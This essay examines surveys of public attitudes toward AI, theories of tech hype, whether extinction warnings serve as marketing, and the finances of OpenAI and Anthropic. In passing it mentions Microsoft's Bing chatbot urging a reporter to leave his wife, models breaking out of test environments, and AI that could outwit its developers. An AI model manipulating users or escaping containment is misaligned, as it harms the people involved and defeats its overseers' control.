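Americans with more education are more likely to use AI, but about as likely as those with less to think it will make society worse. In NORC's November 2025 survey, 78% of college graduates used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of people with no more than a high school education. Graduates were also more likely to trust the information it gave them (61% compared with 41%). But 54% of graduates expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years, close to the 52% in the least educated group.

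In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll of 1,562 adults, 60% of Americans in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59% of those in households earning less than $50,000 expected more harm than good. Articles about AI and inequality often cite these figures, but Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll has replaced them.

| Household income | More good, 2025 | More harm, 2025 | More good, 2026 | More harm, 2026 |
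|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% | 59% | 26% | 60% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 36% | 46% | 38% | 55% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 49% | 37% | 37% | 55% |
| Over $200,000 | 60% | 30% | 52% | 41% |

The poorest group was pessimistic in 2025 and stayed that way. The second-highest income group changed most, from clearly leaning optimistic about AI to clearly leaning pessimistic. Optimism fell 8 points among households earning more than $200,000, though this may be partly chance because there are few such households. They are now the only income group in which optimists outnumber pessimists.

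Fox News also found that 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 were favourable to AI, compared with 43% of all voters. This difference may reflect occupation rather than income itself. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 62% of workers in the highest income group used AI to do their jobs, compared with 11% in the lowest. The South Carolina tracker found that people in creative and knowledge-based industries used AI for work or study far more than average, and that manual and service workers were more likely to expect harm from it. Testing this explanation would require comparing people who do the same kind of work for different pay.

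Support for AI among the rich also varies by use. In Quinnipiac's poll, 66% of the highest income group and 34% of the lowest expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, but in education the figures were 34% and 26%. Perhaps well-off people expect AI to assist their doctor and poorer people expect to get AI instead of a doctor, but the poll didn't ask about this.

### Frequency of use

Attitudes toward AI differ most by how often people use it. Data for Progress surveyed 1,228 likely voters in February 2026. Everything-PR reports that AI's net rating in that poll was +57 among daily users and −42 among people who rarely or never used it, a gap of 99 points. The gap was 35 points by age, 26 by sex and 14 by party.

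That comparison overstates the importance of frequency of use. It leaves out everyone between daily users and those who rarely or never use AI, who presumably hold more moderate views, whereas the comparison of men with women includes nearly the whole sample. Leaving out the middle-aged would probably widen the age gap too. Net ratings also make any gap look bigger, because each person who moves from unfavourable to favourable adds to one share and subtracts from the other. When few people are undecided, a net gap of 99 points means a difference of about 50 points in the share who like AI.

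Surveys with random samples also find a very large difference between people who use AI and those who don't. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 74% of people who used AI tools very often expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. The figure was 50% among those who used them sometimes, 28% among those who used them rarely and 20% among those who never did. In NORC's November survey, 66% of daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 19% of non-users.

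Daily users are much more positive about AI, yet in the Rutgers survey they were just as worried as everyone else. This is probably because people can approve of AI and still worry about it. Quinnipiac's 2026 poll found a similar pattern for knowledge. Among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm, by 40% to 22%.

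### Acceptance by task

Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 4% for companionship. These users choose to ask and can ignore the answer. People are much less willing to accept AI when they have no such choice, as when an employer's software processes their job application. Quinnipiac asked in April 2025 whether people would be comfortable with four uses of this kind.

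| Comfortable with AI to | All adults | Very frequent users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help police identify suspects | 53% | 64% | 44% |
| Screen job applications | 30% | 47% | 16% |
| Screen loan applications | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| Screen health insurance claims | 23% | 37% | 15% |

Even among the most frequent users, most didn't want an insurer to use AI on their claims, though three quarters expected it to do more good than harm in their own lives.

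The stakes alone can't explain the order of the table, since a wrongful arrest is worse than a refused loan. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor who commented on the results, suggested that people see facial recognition as protecting society rather than judging them personally. Trust in whoever operates the system may matter as much. Biały and colleagues found that people can rely on their confidence in an institution in place of confidence in its AI. Republicans were 21 points more comfortable than Democrats with police use.

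People also care whether AI makes the final decision. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who gets medical treatment first. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in those decisions. Many would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

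The same poll asked people what they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust, but patients could sensibly want both without distrusting AI, because a less accurate reader may still catch mistakes that the better one misses.

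Gallup asked whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. Americans still rate AI below people on every task Gallup has tracked since 2023, but fewer now say it is worse at driving, financial advice and medical advice. Views of its hiring recommendations have hardly changed. The share who think AI does better than people has grown only for homework help, from 26% to 29%. Yet 64% in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll expected AI to do more harm than good in education. These views are compatible, since parents may worry about AI because it does homework well.

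In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI in financial services and 48% had little or no trust in it, according to the Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research. Leisure and entertainment was the only sector in which trust matched distrust. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, though this doesn't mean they would refuse to deal with AI.

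### Differences between countries

Americans were among the most wary of AI in Pew's 25-country survey from the spring of 2025, which the Economics Observatory summarises. In the US, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Concern outweighed excitement everywhere except in Israel and South Korea. In every country, adults aged 50 and over were more likely to be concerned than those aged 18 to 34. The gap was 15 points in Britain (46% against 31%) and 41 points in Greece (59% against 18%), so pessimism about AI among young people may be a recent American development.

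A survey by the polling company Ipsos for Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found more positive attitudes, at least outside rich countries. Everything-PR reports that 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States. According to the Economics Observatory, respondents on balance saw more benefits than drawbacks in every country with a national income per head below about $36,000, adjusted for local prices.

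Within the United States, richer people like AI more, so the wariness in rich countries must come from something other than personal wealth. Some rich countries are also exceptions to the pattern, including Singapore, which is optimistic, and South Korea and Israel, where excitement matched or outweighed concern. Part of the pattern may come from the sampling. Ipsos polls online, and in poorer countries online panels tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average. If such people like AI more, as they do in the United States, the survey will overstate enthusiasm in those countries.

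Another explanation is fear of losing work to AI. A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, also described by the Economics Observatory, found less optimism about AI's economic effects in more developed countries. The study's proposed explanation is that generative AI threatens the service work common there, while people in poorer countries see a chance to modernise and make up for missing skills. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit American workers well. Chatbots can most easily take over white-collar work, yet 50% of white-collar workers expected more harm than good from AI in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, compared with 59% of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers also benefit more from the tools, which may offset the threat.

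Trust in institutions fits the American case better. Everything-PR cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. This was the lowest share in any country surveyed, and the average was 54%. But one country at the bottom of two lists is weak evidence, and people in some countries may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government. A better test would compare countries with similar incomes and economies to see whether AI is more popular where trust is higher.

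### Whether use leads to approval

NORC concludes from the gap between users and non-users that trust and use "reinforce one another". That may be true, but the gap would look the same if using AI didn't change people's opinions and those who already liked it were more likely to use it. A third factor could also cause the gap, such as an office job that both gives people AI tools and pays well enough to make them optimistic about the future.

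There is some evidence that opinion affects use. In the South Carolina tracker, people cited lack of trust as a reason for avoiding AI twice as often as a year earlier, a faster rise than for any other reason. However, people's explanations of their own behaviour are not always reliable.

It is tempting to argue that use can't produce approval, because use has soared and approval has dropped. The numbers don't support this argument. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, about 47% of people who had ever used AI and 20% of those who had not expected more good than harm, a difference of 27 points. By 2026, the share who had never used it was 6 points lower. Even if all those new users had adopted the opinions of the existing ones, optimism would have risen by only

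0.06 × 27 = 1.6 points.

Optimism fell by 4 points, but other causes could easily have masked a small positive effect of use. A small effect could also have been masked among women, whose rapid adoption would have narrowed the gap in approval by only a couple of points. Young people's attitudes are harder to reconcile with the idea that familiarity increases approval, because they were already heavy users when their views became more negative.

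A panel study, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could do better. With two rounds of interviews, a researcher could estimate

approval₂ = *a* + *b* × approval₁ + *c* × use₁

use₂ = *d* + *e* × use₁ + *f* × approval₁

where the small numbers mark the round. If *c* is positive, then among people who started with the same opinion, the heavier users later became more favourable. If *f* is positive, then among people who started with the same level of use, those who liked AI more went on to use it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the kind of data this requires, because it interviewed most of its respondents twice in 2026. Two rounds four months apart are not ideal, though. A promotion between the interviews could change both a person's habits and their outlook, and it takes at least three rounds to separate such changes from lasting differences between people. Epoch AI's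 *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly survey, begun in October, that asks random samples of Americans about both their use of AI and their feelings about it. It could show which of the two moves first in the country as a whole, but only repeated interviews with the same people could show it for individuals.

A randomised trial would be the cleanest way to test whether using AI makes people approve of it. Suppose a researcher recruits people who seldom use AI and offers a random half of them a free subscription and some training. Because the offer is random, the two groups should be similar in income, job and outlook. Suppose that three months later, 60% of the people with the offer use AI regularly, compared with 20% of the others, and 34% approve of AI, compared with 30%. The offer raised regular use by 40 percentage points and approval by 4, so approval rose by 4 / 0.4 = 10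 points among the people who became regular users because of the offer. This assumes that the offer changed opinions only through use, and not by making people grateful for a gift, for example. The trial would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference in approval.

A second trial could test whether attitudes affect use by randomly showing people favourable or alarming material about AI and then recording how much they use it. Neither trial would show how people feel after AI has sorted their job applications and insurance claims for years, an experience that a free subscription can't reproduce.

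## What counts as hype, and three things "it is marketing" can mean

Much of what people know about AI comes from the companies that sell it or from their critics. When critics call a statement about AI "marketing", they may mean that the speaker doesn't believe it, that it is exaggerated, or that it helps sell AI. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### What hype is

Hype consists of public statements that raise expectations of a technology beyond what the evidence supports. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it more strictly, counting any claim about an AI system's abilities as hype unless reproducible research or rigorous theory supports it. The stricter definition works for products already on sale, but it would make even a cautious prediction about AGI count as hype, because nobody can run experiments on the future.

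In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Intemann (2022) points out that almost every scientific claim goes beyond the existing evidence, because generalising and predicting require it. She defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of a technology's benefits, and what counts as inappropriate depends on the audience and the purpose. One of her examples is a Stanford trial of a stem cell treatment for stroke. The trial tested only safety, in just eighteen patients, six of whom had serious adverse effects, but the Washington Post ran a headline about researchers "stunned" by an experiment that had helped a patient walk. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, so a reader could form a false belief even though few of the sentences were false.

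Hype is therefore different from lying, because someone who hypes a product may believe every word. Intemann treats the blood-testing company Theranos mainly as a case of fraud, because it made up what its technology could do. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) argues that people who hype technology are "bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning they don't care whether what they say is true.

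Ordinary sales exaggeration is less of a problem. When a café advertises the best coffee in town, its customers know roughly how much to discount the claim, and they can taste the coffee. Few people know how much to discount a claim about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

A sincere forecast can also prove wrong without having been hype. In a clip Hendrix plays in the March 2026 podcast episode *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Elon Musk says that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year". Whether this was hype depends on how strong the evidence was when he said it, not on what happens in 2027. A reckless prediction sometimes comes true, and a careful forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should expect three in ten not to happen. Musk's "no later than" leaves almost no room for error, so it needs much stronger evidence than his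 "might".

Warnings are harder to classify because definitions of hype differ. Intemann's definition excludes them because it covers only exaggerated benefits. *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* (Bourne, 2024) also counts exaggerated risks, and describes the open letters of 2023 as "doomsday hype". This wider use makes sense because a warning of extinction raises expectations of the technology's power, even though it lowers expectations of its benefits. Such a warning is still hype only if the evidence doesn't support it.

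### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the inflated picture of a technology but responds with dread instead of hope.

Vinsel made this argument about chatbots in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. He discussed Sam Altman's claim that AI would outdo the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined, along with the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He thought Altman's enthusiasm and the letter's alarm both promoted "feverish visions of the future" that had little to do with what businesses could reliably do with the tools. He advised managers to ask about the evidence before considering what the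 technology might lead to.

Criti-hype can produce bad policy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to spot dissidents in public with great accuracy. If the software doesn't work, his warning is free publicity for the manufacturers. A ban on using it at protests would also still let employers use it on job applicants, who could be harmed by its errors.

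But the label fits only if the picture is inflated. A critic who in 2023 predicted the break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 could easily have been accused of criti-hype. Vinsel's own article quotes futurist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If Amara was right, the same forecast can overstate a technology's effects over the next year and understate them over the next twenty.

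### How promises attract money and people

Sociologists of expectations study the effects of public promises, whether or not the promises are true. Bourne cites an account by Susi Geiger and Nicole Gross in which heated public discussion of a new technology draws investment into research, which then lets the technology develop into something people can sell. In this way, the promise helps bring about what it predicts. Hendrix describes a similar loop in AI, where the trillions invested both require hype and cause it, and critics argue that this loop helps pay for AGI.

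Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of building a useful household robot with its current money, and a 40% chance if investors give it more. Investors will fund it only if they think the chance is at least 30%. If they believe it is 10%, they keep their money and it stays at 10%, but if they believe it is 40%, they invest and it becomes 40%. Either belief turns out to be correct, and a confident public promise can move investors from the lower estimate to the higher one. A founder who says 40% is therefore right as long as investors believe her. A founder who says that success is certain is exaggerating whether or not they believe her, even if the robot eventually works.

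Promises also create pressure to deliver. Bourne notes that venture capital funds typically sell their stakes after five years or more, so a start-up they fund has limited time to show results. Rivals feel the pressure too, as when Microsoft, Google and IBM hurried to release their own chatbots after ChatGPT appeared.

Bourne lists Google Glass among the gadgets that failed despite heavy promotion. The consulting firm Gartner draws the usual course of events as a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then falls into a "trough of disillusionment". *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising* (Zhu, Yao and Lupetti, 2026) reports that Gartner placed generative AI just past the peak in 2024. Bareis notes that critics call the curve a "folk theory" without an empirical basis. It also fits the American surveys poorly, because a single curve can't show that people have become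 more negative about AI since 2024 while using it more.

### How ChatGPT became a sensation

Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles, all from November 2022 to August 2024. This was a close reading for metaphors, motifs and stories, so the results describe how people talked about chatbots but don't measure the effect of that talk.

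Bareis identifies four elements in the hype. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, and an early ChatGPT page invited users to "Ask me anything" although the program could not look anything up. Journalists and users then discovered the chatbots' disturbing side, most famously when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged the Times reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Newspapers also covered the industry as a battle between giants. Finally, the open letters of 2023 added warnings of apocalypse to the existing promises of salvation. Bareis argues that awe and panic both kept attention on chatbots and pressured rivals to compete and politicians to regulate.

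The companies did not create all of this hype themselves. Bareis found that the battle metaphor came more from the Times than from chief executives, and quotes Google's Sundar Pichai telling the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Warnings of apocalypse also cannot fully explain ChatGPT's early popularity. It had 100 million users by February 2023, before either open letter was published, although Musk had already called it "scary good".

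The weakest part of the argument is the claim that these people don't care about the truth. Close reading of public statements can't establish this, because a sincere enthusiast and an indifferent one could write the same blog post. The 17 figures also include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists whose position is very different from that of a chief executive whose company sells a chatbot. Bareis concludes that the best defence against hype is to ignore the people who spread it, since even criticism gives them attention, but this would be poor advice if one of their warnings were true.

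### Hype in AI advertising

Zhu and colleagues collected 53 promotional videos, released between August 2022 and July 2024, for 29 generative AI products used by designers and other creative workers. Nearly all came from the companies' official YouTube channels, and the researchers favoured the most-viewed videos. They divided the videos into 248 segments, labelled the words, images and sales techniques in each, and through discussion grouped the labels into six patterns of hype with 15 subcategories. One video could show several patterns.

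| Pattern | What the advertisements do | Videos out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | Hide how the product works, inflate its results, leave out risks or call it magic | 50 |
| Democratise AI | Promise that anyone can use it, or that it will extend people's abilities or free them from dull work | 23 |
| Prophesy AI | Promise a transformed future or promote unfinished features | 16 |
| Anthropomorphise AI | Present the product as a companion, partner or muse | 15 |
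| AI washing | Borrow ChatGPT's prestige, make slanted comparisons or offer AI as a cure for everything | 11 |
| Fearmongering | Suggest that people without the product will miss out or become obsolete | 8 |

The first figure depends on a broad definition. An advertisement could count as mystifying AI because it didn't mention risks, and only eight of the videos made any claim about safety or compliance. Advertisements for cameras rarely discuss risks either. Researchers would have to code advertisements for other products in the same way to find out whether AI advertising is unusually inflated. Zhu and colleagues also found that most videos mixed hype with more responsible communication, such as a note that the footage was unmodified output.

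The figure for fear matters more to the marketing claim. Only eight videos appealed to fear, and they used the fear of falling behind, not of extinction. This agrees with what Serazio found in AI commercials. Companies don't seem to put warnings of extinction in their paid advertisements, so if those warnings are marketing, the marketing takes place in interviews, essays and open letters.

### Three versions of the marketing claim

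Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" could mean any of three things. The intent claim is that speakers don't believe what they say, or say it in order to sell. The exaggeration claim is that their statements overstate what AI can or will do. The effect claim is that the statements benefit the companies, whatever the speakers believe.

These claims are logically independent. Imagine a breeder of guard dogs who warns visitors that one of his dogs could kill a man. Whether he is exaggerating depends on the dog, whether he is sincere depends on what he thinks of the dog, and whether the warning brings in money depends on his customers. He might be honest and correct, and still sell the dog to somebody who wants a fierce one. Or he might think the dog is harmless and invent the danger to raise the price, when the dog really could kill a man. Either warning could lose him the sale if his visitors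 have small children.

The intent claim covers two accusations, that the speaker is lying and that he has a commercial motive. The breeder may believe that the dog is dangerous but mention it only because it helps him sell. Evidence that he is sincere would then answer only the first accusation.

Evidence for one claim can still bear on another. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company's warning is insincere, and then learn that the warning was profitable. If 90% of insincere warnings and 60% of sincere ones are profitable, the chance that this one is insincere rises to about 27%. That justifies a little more suspicion, but the warning is still probably sincere.

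LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) explain in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* how sincere people can mislead an audience. Many terms in AI have a broad everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. Researchers may say a model is "reasoning" when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. An influential paper on this technique left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but claimed in its title that the technique "elicits reasoning". A researcher may mean only the narrow sense while an investor hears the broad one, and anyone challenged can say they meant only the narrow one. LaCroix and colleagues call such ambiguity strategic because institutions reward it, and stress that no speaker has to intend to deceive.

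Serazio makes the clearest claim that warnings about AI have the effect of marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio counts that warning as part of the sales pitch anyway, "intentional or not". Evidence that such warnings drive away customers and investors would refute this claim, but proof that Coxon was sincere, or even right, would not.

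Serazio's inference that an AI capable of ending civilisation could also answer email is open to doubt. People who warn about extinction often say that AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, which would be a serious defect in an assistant. Their warning makes the product sound powerful but unreliable, and an office manager may care more about reliability.

The effect claim also needs a comparison. A company gets attention from almost anything it says, so a warning counts as good marketing only if it brings in more money, standing or influence than silence or an optimistic promise would have.

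### One sentence from three speakers

Suppose three people say that AI could cause human extinction within ten years. One is the chief executive of an AI company that is about to sell shares to the public. Another has just resigned from that company, and the third is an academic with no stake in AI.

All three have said the same thing, so if one is exaggerating, they all are. But one may know more than the others. If the former employee has worked with unreleased models, her warning is some evidence about what those models can do, and it would be worth asking what she saw.

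The intent claim is most plausible for the chief executive, who has an obvious motive. But a company selling shares to the American public has to disclose serious risks, so lawyers may have insisted on the sentence. The employee's resignation is a costly signal, an act too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses, because she gave up a salary. It is good evidence that she means what she says, though not that she is right, and it is weaker evidence if she has another well-paid job waiting. The intent claim hardly applies to the academic, who has nothing to sell.

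The speakers may rank in the opposite order under the effect claim. Investors expect a chief executive to make the product sound powerful and can discount what he says. They have less reason to discount the employee or the academic, so their warnings might raise the share price more than his. But the employee is also accusing her former company of recklessness, which could make hiring harder and bring in regulators. Which effect is larger depends on how investors, employees and officials respond, not on whether she is sincere.

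### Critics who disagree about AI itself

Some critics think AI is weak and oversold. LaCroix and colleagues write that artificial intelligence as companies advertise it does not exist. These critics' argument depends on the exaggeration claim, which they can apply to both promises and warnings. They don't need to show that anyone is insincere, but their argument becomes much weaker if AI turns out to be as capable as the companies say.

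Other critics think AI is powerful and dangerous. Coxon told his readers not to "underestimate the power of this technology", so it would be hard for him to argue that the companies overstate it. Critics like him can argue that the companies exaggerate the benefits of AI or their ability to control it. They can also make an intent claim, such as that executives issue warnings to look responsible while they continue building AI.

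The same news can therefore support one group's view and weaken the other's. A model breaking out of a test environment is evidence against the view that AI is feeble, but it is what the other critics feared. The two groups may also want different laws. Someone who thinks emotion-reading software doesn't work has reason to ban its sale altogether, while someone who thinks it works too well may be content to keep it away from the police.

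## The argument that hype and fear raise money for building AGI

The most common version of the marketing claim is about money. Critics put it in different ways, but most of them seem to have something like this in mind:

1. Building AGI costs more than AI companies earn.
2. Investors make up the difference, and they pay for the power they expect AI to have.
3. A warning that AI could end the world implies that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
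4. So promises and warnings both help the companies raise money, attract staff and gain standing.
5. So the companies have a motive to make both.

The argument depends on how investors react, because somebody who believes a warning might decide to put their money elsewhere.

### What the companies spend and earn

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). It spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). In 2026, it expects to pay out $45 billion more in cash than it takes in (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026, citing The Information).

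OpenAI's sales have also stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections.

Investors have covered the gap so far. In March 2026 OpenAI raised a record $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026).

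Anthropic is a harder case for the critics. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must publish its accounts and risks, usually in a filing called an S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report in The Register that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment caused by the rise in the company's valuation. The operating loss, the amount Anthropic lost by running its business, was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that its cash flow was positive and that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

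Anthropic nevertheless raised another $81.3 billion on 19 November in its initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the IPO as a record. Anthropic most likely raised the money to pay for computing power it has agreed to buy. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives $441 billion, presumably because the two counts include different contracts. OpenAI has commitments of $750 billion up to 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

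| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recent revenue, as a yearly pace | About $50 billion | About $68 billion |
| Operating loss in one quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Largest fundraising of 2026 | $122 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Valuation at that time | $852 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Computing commitments | $750 billion | Roughly $800 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, and its yearly pace is four times that. At these rates, the commitments equal 15 years of revenue for OpenAI and nearly 12 for Anthropic. Current profits can't pay for these commitments, so the claim that AGI costs more than the companies earn is true of both companies' plans, although Anthropic's current business comes close to supporting itself.

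The argument applies less to Google, which can pay for much of its AI research out of advertising. Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction even though Google DeepMind needed outside investors much less than OpenAI did. But even the largest technology companies have begun to borrow. Matthew Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* puts their AI infrastructure spending at $410 billion for 2025 and an expected $650 billion for 2026, a growing share of it borrowed. Scherer notes that many data centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash could follow if AI merely progresses more slowly than markets expect. Borrowers in that position need lenders to believe that AI will transform the economy soon.

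### Why investors would pay for a promise

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, make the case about investors in their book *The AI Con*. They argue in an extract, *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, that AGI has no accepted definition but attracts a great deal of venture capital. Generative AI firms received $41.5 billion in venture deals in 2023. That year the consulting firm McKinsey suggested that generative AI might add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, an estimate that Bender and Hanna consider part of the hype.

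*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI's promise attracts investors. A promise to transform civilisation at an unspecified date is nearly impossible to check, so it can hold their attention for much longer than ordinary hype. It also attracts people who want different things from the technology, and its promoters can change the promise after a disappointment. The paper contrasts this with insulin, whose purpose is so narrow that a failure would be obvious and hard to recover from. The argument is theoretical and based on public statements and documents, so it explains how vagueness could attract money without measuring how much it has attracted.

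The size of the prize matters too. Suppose an investor thinks an AI company has a 90% chance of becoming an ordinary successful business worth $500 billion, and a 10% chance of building AGI and being worth $10 trillion. In billions of dollars, the company's expected value is

0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,450.

More than two thirds of that comes from the small chance of AGI. If a confident speech by the chief executive persuades the investor that the chance is 15%, the expected value becomes

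0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × 10,000 = 1,925.

The speech has added $475 billion, although the company's products have not changed. I made up these figures for illustration, but any investor who reasons like this will be very sensitive to small changes in the apparent chance of AGI.

However, investors may be looking only at sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, and investors could want a share of that without believing in AGI. At the IPO, they valued Anthropic at about 22 times its yearly revenue. If a mature company were worth five times its revenue, Anthropic's sales would have to grow a little over fourfold to justify the price. Expecting that much growth is optimistic, but much less so than expecting a machine that can do nearly all mental work.

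Critics can point to OpenAI instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) reports that the company wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% higher than in March, even though its sales had just stopped growing. Critics can argue that investors who agree to that price must be paying for something other than current revenue. But Radar Digital describes the $20 billion as a reduced target, which suggests that investors do care about sales and that talk of AGI can't easily make up for weak ones.

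The critics' argument is stronger for earlier years. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had very little revenue then, so Microsoft was paying mostly for what it might do later.

### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, AGI also directly affected OpenAI's finances because the term appeared in its agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in partly economic terms, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but the agreement reportedly used a blunter test. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the clause on his blog, traces that test to a report that AGI meant systems capable of producing $100 billion in profits. By this definition, a company losing $13.5 billion a quarter does not have AGI, however advanced its models are.

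Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), this gave OpenAI possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. OpenAI said that under the new terms it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

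These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to say that it had built AGI. If it owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, for example, then at November's sales pace it would save $10 billion for each year without the payments. Microsoft's interests were mixed. It received the payments, so it would prefer a late declaration, but it also owned 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $135 billion that would gain value if other investors thought AGI was near.

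The incentive to declare AGI did not last long. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the procedure for declaring it were unchanged, but on 27 April OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement. OpenAI will now pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap. eWeek's *Microsoft and OpenAI Rewrote Their Marriage Contract* notes that the payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively.

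OpenAI therefore can no longer avoid these payments by declaring AGI. If it still profits from talking about AGI, it must do so by influencing what investors, staff and customers expect.

### Whether danger implies a valuable product

Promises of AGI obviously appeal to investors, but the critics also have to explain why warnings would. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gives a short explanation in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, where he writes that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" He lists this among several incentives to spread fear, but attributes it only to "a few enterprising entrepreneurs".

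Other critics apply this argument to the industry as a whole. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling everybody that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that stories of "rogue" AI agents get the companies into the news and impress potential investors.

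Being able to destroy the world isn't enough to make something valuable. An engineered virus might also be able to do that, but few people would invest in one. The critics' best answer is that the general ability that would make AI dangerous would also make it useful. A system that could outwit its developers and take control of laboratories could presumably also do a lot of profitable work, if someone could get it to do so.

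A harder problem is that a product which might kill its buyers invites bans and lawsuits. The natural response is the title of a Current Affairs article, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Less extreme dangers can also cost a company money. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing about possible liabilities from AI agents that its insurance might not cover.

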